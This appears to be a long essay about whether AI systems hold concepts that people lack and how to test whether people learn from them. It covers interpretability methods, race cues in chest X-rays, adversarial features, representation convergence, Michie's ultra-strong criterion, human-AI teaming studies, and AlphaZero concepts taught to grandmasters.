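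Some of what autoencoders miss is systematic. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, who called the missing part "dark matter" in a 2024 paper, found that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same passages as smaller ones. But the missing part need not contain any unfamiliar concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the method assumes that features are directions and that only a few are active at once, so it could miss a familiar concept stored in another form. Researchers have found, for example, that some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

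### Natural Language Autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary text. The method uses two copies of the language model under study, called the verbaliser and the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

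The researchers measure success as 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and V is the average squared distance between the activations and their mean. Perfect rebuilding scores 1, and guessing the mean every time scores 0. Initial training on summaries of text that another model had written gave the two copies a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still lost 20% to 40% of the variance.

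The part that survives seems to be carried by the ordinary meaning of the words. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which would be unlikely if the verbaliser were using a private code. The descriptions can also capture something that affects behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The new line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

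However, many details in the descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable. Researchers can check a description against the passage, but they have no independent record of what else the model represents. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* notes that a description mentioning dogs when the text is a baking recipe is unlikely to be a true account of the underlying computation, but that nobody can rule it out. A strange description could therefore be a mistake or a clumsy report of a concept that people do not have.

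The method also favours human concepts. Without the practice on summaries, some early runs drifted into garbled text that the reconstructor could use but people could not, even while their scores rose. The researchers prevented this because they wanted readable descriptions, but the same precautions could push the verbaliser towards the nearest familiar idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise a concern, which they call speculative, that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words.

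### The Jacobian Lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that a model is ready to talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian Lens, measures how a small change to an activation at one layer would alter the final layer, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer:

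J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt.

Each token has its own direction in this scheme. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that combine a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

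That small share has a large effect on what a model reports. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It would have answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". They repeated the experiment with fuller representations of concepts, splitting each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new answer among the model's five most likely words in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part, scaled to the same strength.

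A concept that does not appear in the lens may still be one that people have, so it does not follow that 90% of a model's activity consists of machine-only concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage whose next word should be an adjective. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it chose an adjective, but the label "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The label did appear when they asked for the part of speech instead. The model had used the distinction both times, and any grammar book explains it. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, notes that the J-space is only meant to approximate the space a model reasons in.

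The sports experiment also shows why variance is a poor measure of importance. If 6% of a representation can largely determine an answer, the 20% to 40% missing from a written description could contain something crucial or almost nothing important. These percentages therefore don't establish a minimum number of machine-only concepts. To find one, researchers would have to locate a particular pattern in the missing part, show that it affects behaviour, and try unsuccessfully to describe it.

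### New words for machine concepts

If existing words don't fit, people could invent new ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach machines. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a good word leaves out enough detail to be reusable but keeps enough to be informative. People can also combine it with other words, as they combine "house" with "boat".

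A new word can also guard against the wishful assumption that a machine's concept matches a human one. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call it something like sentiment-M, with M for machine, as a reminder that it may differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has examined.

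One objection is that people can already describe a new idea with a longer combination of old words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede this, but say that long descriptions are too cumbersome to think and talk with. This is an argument from convenience, and it suggests that many machine concepts might be describable in ordinary language. They also accept that naming a concept is not the same as understanding it. Researchers can use a label such as "feature 804" to refer to a concept, but they still have to learn when the concept applies and what follows from it.

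Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and initially gave it the internal code of an unrelated word, such as "single". They then trained only that code, using 2,100 examples in which a question ended "Give me a [new word] answer" and the response had some chosen quality, such as being one sentence long.

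The researchers trained a word for each of seven simple qualities of answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. When the researchers asked the model what each word meant, it could often give a definition, even though it had not been trained on any. For example, it described the responses for the "wrong answer" word as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

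The researchers tested such definitions by substituting them for the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Definitions that another model had compiled from a twelve-question interview closed 83% of the gap on average, while the best single-word synonym for each quality averaged 39%. The test is useful because it does not rely on whether a definition sounds sensible to people.

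Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a one-sentence answer. The synonym sounded wrong, but it worked. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but the concept behind it is brevity, which people understand. The finding shows that models can share an association between words that people would not expect, not that they share a concept that people do not have.

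Most of the other trained words also stood for qualities that people had chosen. The word that came closest to capturing a machine's own distinction stood for answers that were more probable than a reference answer according to a stronger Gemini model. The model being trained produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. People can define this quality in a sentence but can't easily recognise it by reading the answers. The experiment taught the distinction to another model, not to a person. Later work, such as *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025), has continued to explore using new words to control models.

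### Race in X-rays

Image recognition provides older and more direct evidence that networks use cues people don't notice. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists had no known way to do this. The researchers tested whether the networks were relying on body mass index or the pattern of diseases, but these predicted race poorly, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.61. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the researchers could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

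The cue might have come from how hospitals made the images rather than from patients' bodies. In 2024, William Lotter studied two widely used collections of chest X-rays and found that technical factors in taking and processing the images influenced the networks' predictions of race. This partly reflected biases in the collections. Adjusting for those factors also reduced a known tendency of diagnostic networks to miss disease more often in some groups of patients.

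Lotter's result explains only part of the effect, but it shows how a doctor can miss a cue that is based on familiar concepts. People understand contrast and the angle of an X-ray beam, but they hadn't thought to look for a connection between these and race, or couldn't see such small differences by eye. The rest of the effect could come from another technical factor, a subtle difference in anatomy or a combination of many weak signals.

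### Useful patterns in altered pictures

An adversarial example is an input, such as a picture of a dog, altered so slightly that people notice no difference but a network classifies it as something else, such as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued more broadly that these alterations exploit patterns that really help to classify ordinary pictures, whereas many researchers had treated the misclassifications as a malfunction.

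They defined a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an opponent changes every picture slightly, in the most damaging way allowed. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary pictures but not after such changes.

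Their main experiment went as follows.

1. They trained a network on ordinary pictures in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships.
2. They altered each picture slightly so that the network would assign it to a randomly chosen class, and gave it that class as its new label. To a person, the resulting collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats or ships.
3. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

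The new network was correct about 63% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The labels had no connection with anything people could see in the training pictures, so the network must have learned from the small alterations. Those alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and ships.

Later work narrowed the claim. In a published discussion of the paper that same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that contained no useful patterns of this kind, so at least some adversarial examples are plain malfunctions. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues tested non-robust features on networks trained in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. The features were much less useful to those networks, and the researchers concluded that the features act more like shortcuts tied to one style of training. Similar networks can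 share a shortcut, so finding the same feature in several of them isn't strong evidence that it would be useful elsewhere.

People may be somewhat sensitive to these patterns too. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (also in 2023) showed people two copies of a picture, each with slight adversarial changes, and asked which looked more like, for instance, a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. The effect was weak, but people presumably couldn't have said what guided them, so a cue they can't report may still affect their perception.

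### Are these cues only artefacts?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some non-robust features may be artefacts of the way a network processes its input. He compared them to lens flare in a photograph. The flare comes from light interacting with the camera and isn't an object in the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, an artefact can still be useful and understandable, but people should find out how the pattern arises before treating it as a discovery about cats or patients.

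A cue that depends on a particular hospital's equipment should stop working when that equipment changes, while one that depends on anatomy should still work in new hospitals and ideally also show up in direct measurements of the body. Gichoya and colleagues tested their networks on data from other sources, and performance stayed high. This suggests the networks weren't relying on a quirk of a single hospital, but they could still have been relying on a technical difference that many hospitals share.

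So far, these studies give good evidence that networks use cues people fail to notice, but weaker evidence that they use concepts people lack. A person who learns that contrast predicts race in a set of X-rays has learned a new fact about two familiar things. A machine-only concept would have to be something more, such as a way of grouping cases that stays useful after people have ruled out technical causes and that they still can't express adequately in familiar terms. Neither the X-ray studies nor the studies of altered pictures have established that networks use such a concept.

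### Will machine and human concepts converge?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim consider the objection that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models improve. The best-known evidence for some kind of convergence comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality. Under this Platonic Representation Hypothesis, pictures and text are different projections of one world, like the shadows in Plato's cave.

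To test this, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures and compared which pictures a vision network places close together with which captions a language model places close together. For example, if a vision network places a photograph of a harbour near one of a ferry, a language model might also place their captions near each other. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision networks, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference.

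A 2026 critique by Gröger, Wen and Brbić weakens the case for convergence. According to *Xeno-Interpretability*, they corrected the usual similarity measures for model size and found much less evidence that representations converge as a whole, though models still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues call the more modest claim, that models converge on close neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Two maps could similarly agree about which towns are next to each other but disagree about the shape of the continent. Huh and colleagues had compared close neighbours, so part of their evidence survives.

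Even if different models learned exactly the same concepts, that would not make the concepts understandable to people. Two networks could learn the same distinction from the same data, and people might still lack an adequate description of it. Similarly, many bees can see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see. People learned about these patterns by using cameras and filters and by studying bees' behavior.

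*Xeno-Interpretability* describes a hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match activity in human brains. If so, the most widely shared machine concepts might also be the easiest to teach to people. But people have no direct access to most of what their brains represent, so a concept could match brain activity and still be one that nobody can use or explain.

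Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks, because success at those tasks may depend on things people don't yet know. But superhuman performance doesn't always require new ideas, as early chess engines showed. If researchers found the same unexplained pattern in networks with different designs, training methods and data, they would have better reason to think it reflected something in the world and was worth trying to learn.

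## How can one tell whether AI has added to human understanding?

Suppose researchers find an unfamiliar pattern in a trained network, and someone explains it to a group of learners. Testing whether the learners can now do something they couldn't do before is a better check than asking whether they understand the pattern.

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, included a check of this kind in his three criteria for machine learning, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than they would by studying the data alone. A system can therefore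 outperform people and still meet only the weak criterion. The retina programs, for example, predict a person's sex far better than eye specialists can, but they don't produce a rule for doing so.

### Rules that students could use but not find

Michie's ultra-strong criterion went untested for decades, until Muggleton and colleagues restated it as two experimentally measurable quantities. Let E be a set of examples, and M(E) the rule that a program M learns from them.

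- C(S, E) is the average accuracy on new cases of people from a population S who have briefly studied the examples.
- C(S, M(E)) is the average accuracy on new cases of people from the same population who have briefly studied the program's rule.

The program passes if the second number is higher. The definition also requires people to answer "without further sight" of the rule.

The researchers tested Metagol, a program that uses inductive logic programming to learn explicit logical rules from examples. They recruited 43 cognitive science students who already knew some logic programming. The students saw facts about a made-up chemistry and had to work out what "exothermic" meant in it. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent". X is related to Y if X is linked to some Z, and Z to Y, by either of two kinds of link.

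Of the 22 students who first tried to find the rule themselves, only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of the concept, then 5.24 on a similar test after reading Metagol's rules. A separate group of 21 students read the rules without first trying to find them, and averaged 4.33. These students had not already taken the test, so practice can't explain why they scored higher than 1.76.

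The gain may be smaller than the starting score suggests. Five of the seven questions only asked whether a relation held, so guessing on those would have earned about 2.5 points. Many students probably left questions blank or chose "don't know", so some of the improvement may reflect a greater willingness to answer. The students also may not have had to remember the rules, and following a rule on the screen takes less understanding than applying one from memory. In another experiment in the same paper, the rules appeared again on the page with the questions, and the account of the chemistry experiment doesn't mention removing them.

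The rule was also an everyday concept in an unfamiliar form. The experiment is good evidence that people can use a rule they failed to find, but it doesn't show that they can learn a concept that only machines use.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked whether a correct explanation can do harm. They defined the explanatory effect as the accuracy of people who studied a machine's explanation minus the accuracy of people who learned without it. A negative effect means the explanation was harmful.

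Their first trials used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, partly because most adults already played it well. The researchers then disguised it as the Island Game, a structurally identical game in which players win by controlling a whole island or three copies of the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in 15 more, which were rotated or flipped versions of the first set. Everyone learned the correct answers during training, but only one group also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

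The rule for winning in two moves is to make two pairs while the opponent has none, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can then block only one of them. With 29 people in each group, those who saw this explanation did significantly better on two-move wins than those who didn't. It made no difference on one-move wins, and on three-move wins the group with explanations got worse after training.

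Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window" that has two limits. An explanation does no good unless applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly, which is why nobody benefited from a rule for spotting a one-move win. It does harm if the rule is too complex to learn. They measure complexity by the number of rules of that size a learner might have to search through:

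number of possible rules = mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

Here n is the number of clauses in the rule, m the number of templates for a clause, p the number of basic concepts, and j the maximum number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so each extra clause multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. There are 1,024 possible rules with two clauses, about a million with four, and about 34 billion with seven, the number of clauses in the three-move rule.

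People do not search through billions of rules, and the evidence for the exact limits is thin. The researchers estimated that people could manage two clauses, or four for students, from descriptions written by participants in the same study, so another experiment would have to confirm those numbers. The main finding is still a useful warning that a correct explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. One remedy is to teach the parts first. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) argues that reusing a concept already learned makes the remaining rule smaller and easier to find.

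The rules in these studies reached people through templates that experts had written by hand. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to replace the experts with language models. They wanted to teach people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in a circuit. The best test divides the suspected locations in half. If a fraction p of them lies on the smaller side, the expected information in bits is

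H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The researchers scored each choice of test by how much information it would give on average. With eight equally likely suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit, while one that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54. They trained people on circuits, then tested them on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three.

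Among the 144 people in the analysis, neither the language models' explanations nor short ones written by experts helped significantly more than learning without explanations in any of the three settings. But language models acting as judges had rated the generated explanations above hand-written templates, including templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. The experts' short explanations did help people who had started well, at least on circuits. The researchers call that finding exploratory, and they sorted people by their performance on a single trial, so it needs repeating. The language models in the study are well behind those of late 2026, which may explain better, but the study gives a good reason to test that on learners instead of asking another model.

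### A worked example

These studies depend on comparing the right scores. In a hypothetical study, engineers have to say which of two alloys will crack first. Random guessing would be right half the time. One group practises on some pairs and sees the correct answers. A second group practises with program A, which gives only its prediction, and a third with program B, which also explains what makes an alloy crack. The numbers below are invented.

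| Group | Before, alone | With the program | Afterwards, alone, on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 60% | – | 64% |
| Program A | 60% | 90% | 62% |
| Program B | 60% | 85% | 78% |

People score higher while using Program A, but someone who copies every answer from a program that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without learning anything about alloys. Once the programs are gone, Program A's group does no better than the group that only practised, while Program B's group keeps most of its gain.

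Practice alone raised scores by four points, so the scores in the last column should be compared with the practice group's score afterwards rather than with the score "before". The explanatory effect is then 78 − 64 = 14 points for program B and 62 − 64 = −2 points for program A. In a small study, a two-point difference could easily be chance. The pairs also have to be new, since people could otherwise remember the answers.

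Even 14 points might come from a rule of thumb, such as "choose the one with more nickel". To find out, the engineers would need pairs for which the rule fails but the explanation works. A test weeks later would show whether the learning lasted.

A real experiment found a pattern similar to program A's. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127%. Its users avoided the loss on the exam, but they did no measurably better than students who had never had a chatbot.

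### Predicting, explaining and answering "what if"

Instead, researchers often test whether people can predict an AI system's output. *Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) used this measure to study whether people can apply their understanding of one system to a related one. For example, one system might estimate the risk of heart disease and the other the risk of diabetes. Body mass index could count equally in both, while chest pain counts for more in the first. People who learned how to adjust the factors from one system to the other were best at matching the second system's decisions and recalling its factors, although the method took more mental effort.

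This is a reasonable way to measure understanding of a system, but not of disease. If the system gives too much weight to chest pain, a learner who predicts its output perfectly has learned its mistake, and a good cardiologist might score worse. A learner can also know how much a factor counts without knowing why it matters.

Asking people to explain what they have learned comes closer to testing whether they know why it works. Muggleton and colleagues found that students who could name a rule also answered more questions about it correctly. Among 78 students, those who recognised the rule for "ancestor" averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. But people can sometimes do a task without being able to describe how. In the Island Game, students who had seen explanations wrote down their strategy for 19 three-move positions. They had chosen the right move in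 14 of these, but none of their descriptions included all the relevant ideas in the right order.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* proposes a test with three participants. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions both separately, and if the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as having scientific understanding. Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, object that a good teacher could fail because of a poor student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass. They would instead test the student before and after the lesson, using different questions on the same material, and test the teacher separately. This is a clear improvement, but it lacks the comparison group that Michie's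 criterion requires, so a student who improved through practice alone could appear to have learned from the teacher.

Barman and colleagues also propose a Scientific Understanding Benchmark, which would test people, AI systems and people using AI systems with three kinds of questions. "What" questions ask for information, such as the charge of an electron. "Why" questions ask for explanations, such as why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. "What if" questions ask how things would change under other conditions, such as what would happen to the rhythm of a weight bouncing on a spring if the spring were stiffer, or if it broke. An agent's score would depend on how many questions it answered correctly, with some kinds counting more than others.

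The "what if" questions are the most demanding, because answering them requires knowing when an explanation applies. They are also the hardest to mark, because if a machine has found something new about a phenomenon, the experts who write the test may not know the right answers. Barman and colleagues suggest collecting such questions and scoring the answers once researchers have settled the questions. They also want test answers kept off the internet, because a system might otherwise repeat them. Their benchmark is a proposal, and it would depend on scientists in each field writing the questions.

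*The Illusion of What If* (2026) compiles 220 open-ended "what if" questions for language models on science, technology, history and society. Most have no single correct answer, so marking them means judging the reasoning. A high score would be evidence about a model's abilities, but it would not show whether people had learned anything.

### Why people overrate what they have grasped

Most of these tests are needed because people can't judge their own understanding accurately. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, and then to write out step by step how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts and film plots, probably because people notice that they've forgotten a capital city more easily than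 they notice a gap in an explanation.

Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could produce similar illusions throughout science. Researchers might mistake a model's accurate predictions for their own understanding of a phenomenon. They might also believe they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or assume that the tools have no point of view. Messeri and Crockett drew on earlier psychology research and did not test their argument with an experiment on scientists.

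Newer experiments with other groups support part of it. The Turkish students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. In a 2026 study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues, people who solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help overestimated their scores by about four points on average. That mistake is about performance, not directly about understanding, but both studies suggest that people find it hard to separate what they can do alone from what they can do with a machine.

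Rozenblit and Keil's method is also an easy partial remedy. People rate their understanding more realistically after writing out an explanation, though this doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

### How well people and AI perform together

Many studies of people working with AI measure only the joint result, which is the middle column of the invented table. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations did well when people were better than the AI at the task, and badly when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks.

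One likely reason for the losses is that people can't always tell when to overrule a more accurate adviser, so they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The comparison is demanding, though, since a doctor and an AI system together might do worse than the system alone but still better than the doctor alone.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same experiments and found that most gave people little chance to learn. A typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which people found out the correct answer after each trial.

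The researchers compared joint performance with that of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, in units of roughly one standard deviation. When people received explanations but no correct answers, the average difference was −0.31, a clear loss. When they received both, it was +0.30, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The second average is based on only 24 results. None of the studies experimentally varied whether people received correct answers, and the studies that provided them may have differed in other ways.

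Still, the pattern makes sense, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who never see the right answer can't find out that it misled them. But people may be learning mostly about the AI. In three studies with detailed records, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow an AI system that was better than they were, provided they had useful signals to go on. This skill is valuable, but someone could have it without understanding the task any better.

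### Judging AI scientists by their students

Ross King led the development of Adam, a robot that investigated yeast genes. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) describes Adam as the first machine to make new scientific discoveries through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Researchers could apply Michie's ultra-strong criterion to such systems too, by testing whether people can use what they learn from the systems to solve new problems.

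Other measures of progress leave out human understanding. King also describes six levels of scientific autonomy, from an ordinary tool to a system that chooses important problems, invents concepts and produces knowledge without human help. A system could reach the highest level without anyone learning from it.

The experiments so far have mostly taught ordinary people simple rules that researchers already understood, although tests with chess grandmasters have gone further. It would be harder to test whether people had learned a discovery at the edge of a science. Perhaps only a few dozen specialists could follow the lesson, too few to detect a small effect. Somebody would also have to write new problems whose answers can be checked without the system being tested, for example by experiment or proof.

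Finding a fair comparison group might be easier. Half the specialists could receive the discovery with the system's explanation, and the other half could receive only the discovery and its data. If both groups did equally well on the new problems, the discovery might have taught them something, but the explanation would have added nothing.

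## What have expert players learned from game programs that surpass them?

Testing specialists on answers that nobody else knows is much less difficult in chess and Go, because the best programs are far stronger than any person and can score every move a person makes. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, a player rated 1,285 points lower would win about one game in 1,600.

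The programs' scores are still estimates, and a newer program may rate its predecessor's top-rated move as a mistake. In 2017 AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that AlphaGo Master lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero a few months later.

### Perfect play without reasons

For chess endgames with only a few pieces left, a computer can work backwards from every possible checkmate to build a database that gives the true result and a best move for every position. In the 1970s Ken Thompson built one for king and queen against king and rook, which players regarded as a fairly routine win for the queen. The American grandmaster Walter Browne then tried to win it against a program that used the database to defend. The first position was winnable in 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within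 the 50 that the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again from another position and won on the fiftieth move. The program often moved its rook far from its king, a defence that players had learned to avoid.

Donald Michie, who proposed the ultra-strong criterion for machine learning, was interested in a harder case, two bishops against a knight. Many players had thought this ending was usually a draw, until Thompson's database showed that the bishops generally win. The endgame specialist John Roycroft studied the database's lines of best play at length but only partly mastered the ending. The English grandmaster John Nunn had more success with such databases in the 1990s and, with a great deal of work, turned them into books of practical guidance. A database gives the best move and the distance to the win, but people have to work out the reasons themselves.

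### Searching AlphaZero for concepts

The most direct attempt to teach experts a program's ideas is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, which Schut and colleagues released in 2023 and published in revised form in 2025. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is winning. A search then uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and records the line it selected and the lines it rejected.

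The researchers assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because some concept is more present in it than in the alternatives. Let z⁺ₜ be the list of intermediate numbers in one layer of the network after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the same list for a rejected line. They looked for a list of weights v, the concept vector, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The product v · z is the weighted sum of the intermediate numbers, and it measures how strongly a position shows the concept. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the method favours those whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most weights at zero. The method also compares the preferred line with rejected lines that branch off at later moves, and it doesn't require anyone to name a concept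 in advance.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then filtered the resulting concepts in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another program could learn each concept. The researchers collected positions that illustrated it. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it separately on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any practice with a stronger teacher might help. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

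The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network. From each set, they extracted basic patterns that combine to reproduce the network's intermediate numbers. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could rebuild its vector more accurately than the human patterns could, however many patterns the researchers used. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

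Passing the second filter is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds. It shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. A concept could pass because grandmasters know it but rarely get the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the world's leading players. Each player first tried four puzzles per concept, covering three or four concepts. They then studied those puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores do not identify the players.

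| Grandmaster | Before | After, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5, and retreated to e3 only after Black attacked it by pushing a pawn to h6. The pawn move weakens the position around Black's king, which makes up for the bishop's extra move. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".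 This player solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant, but they present the study only as a proof of concept. A simpler check gives weaker support, because a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely.

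A bigger problem is that the grandmasters, unlike the student networks, had no control group. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions before trying the same final puzzles. Without such a group, it remains possible that the players mostly learned to expect a strange-looking answer. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway. The scoring may also have hidden some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their final comments and then chose a different one.

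The study also didn't state any concept clearly. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop move as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses. That would fit a lot of good chess, and they concede that it isn't obvious what the example positions have in common. The grandmasters showed some understanding, since they could explain individual moves and sometimes find similar ones in new positions. But nobody tested whether they could say when the idea applies and when it fails, and coining a new word for it would not show whether they could.

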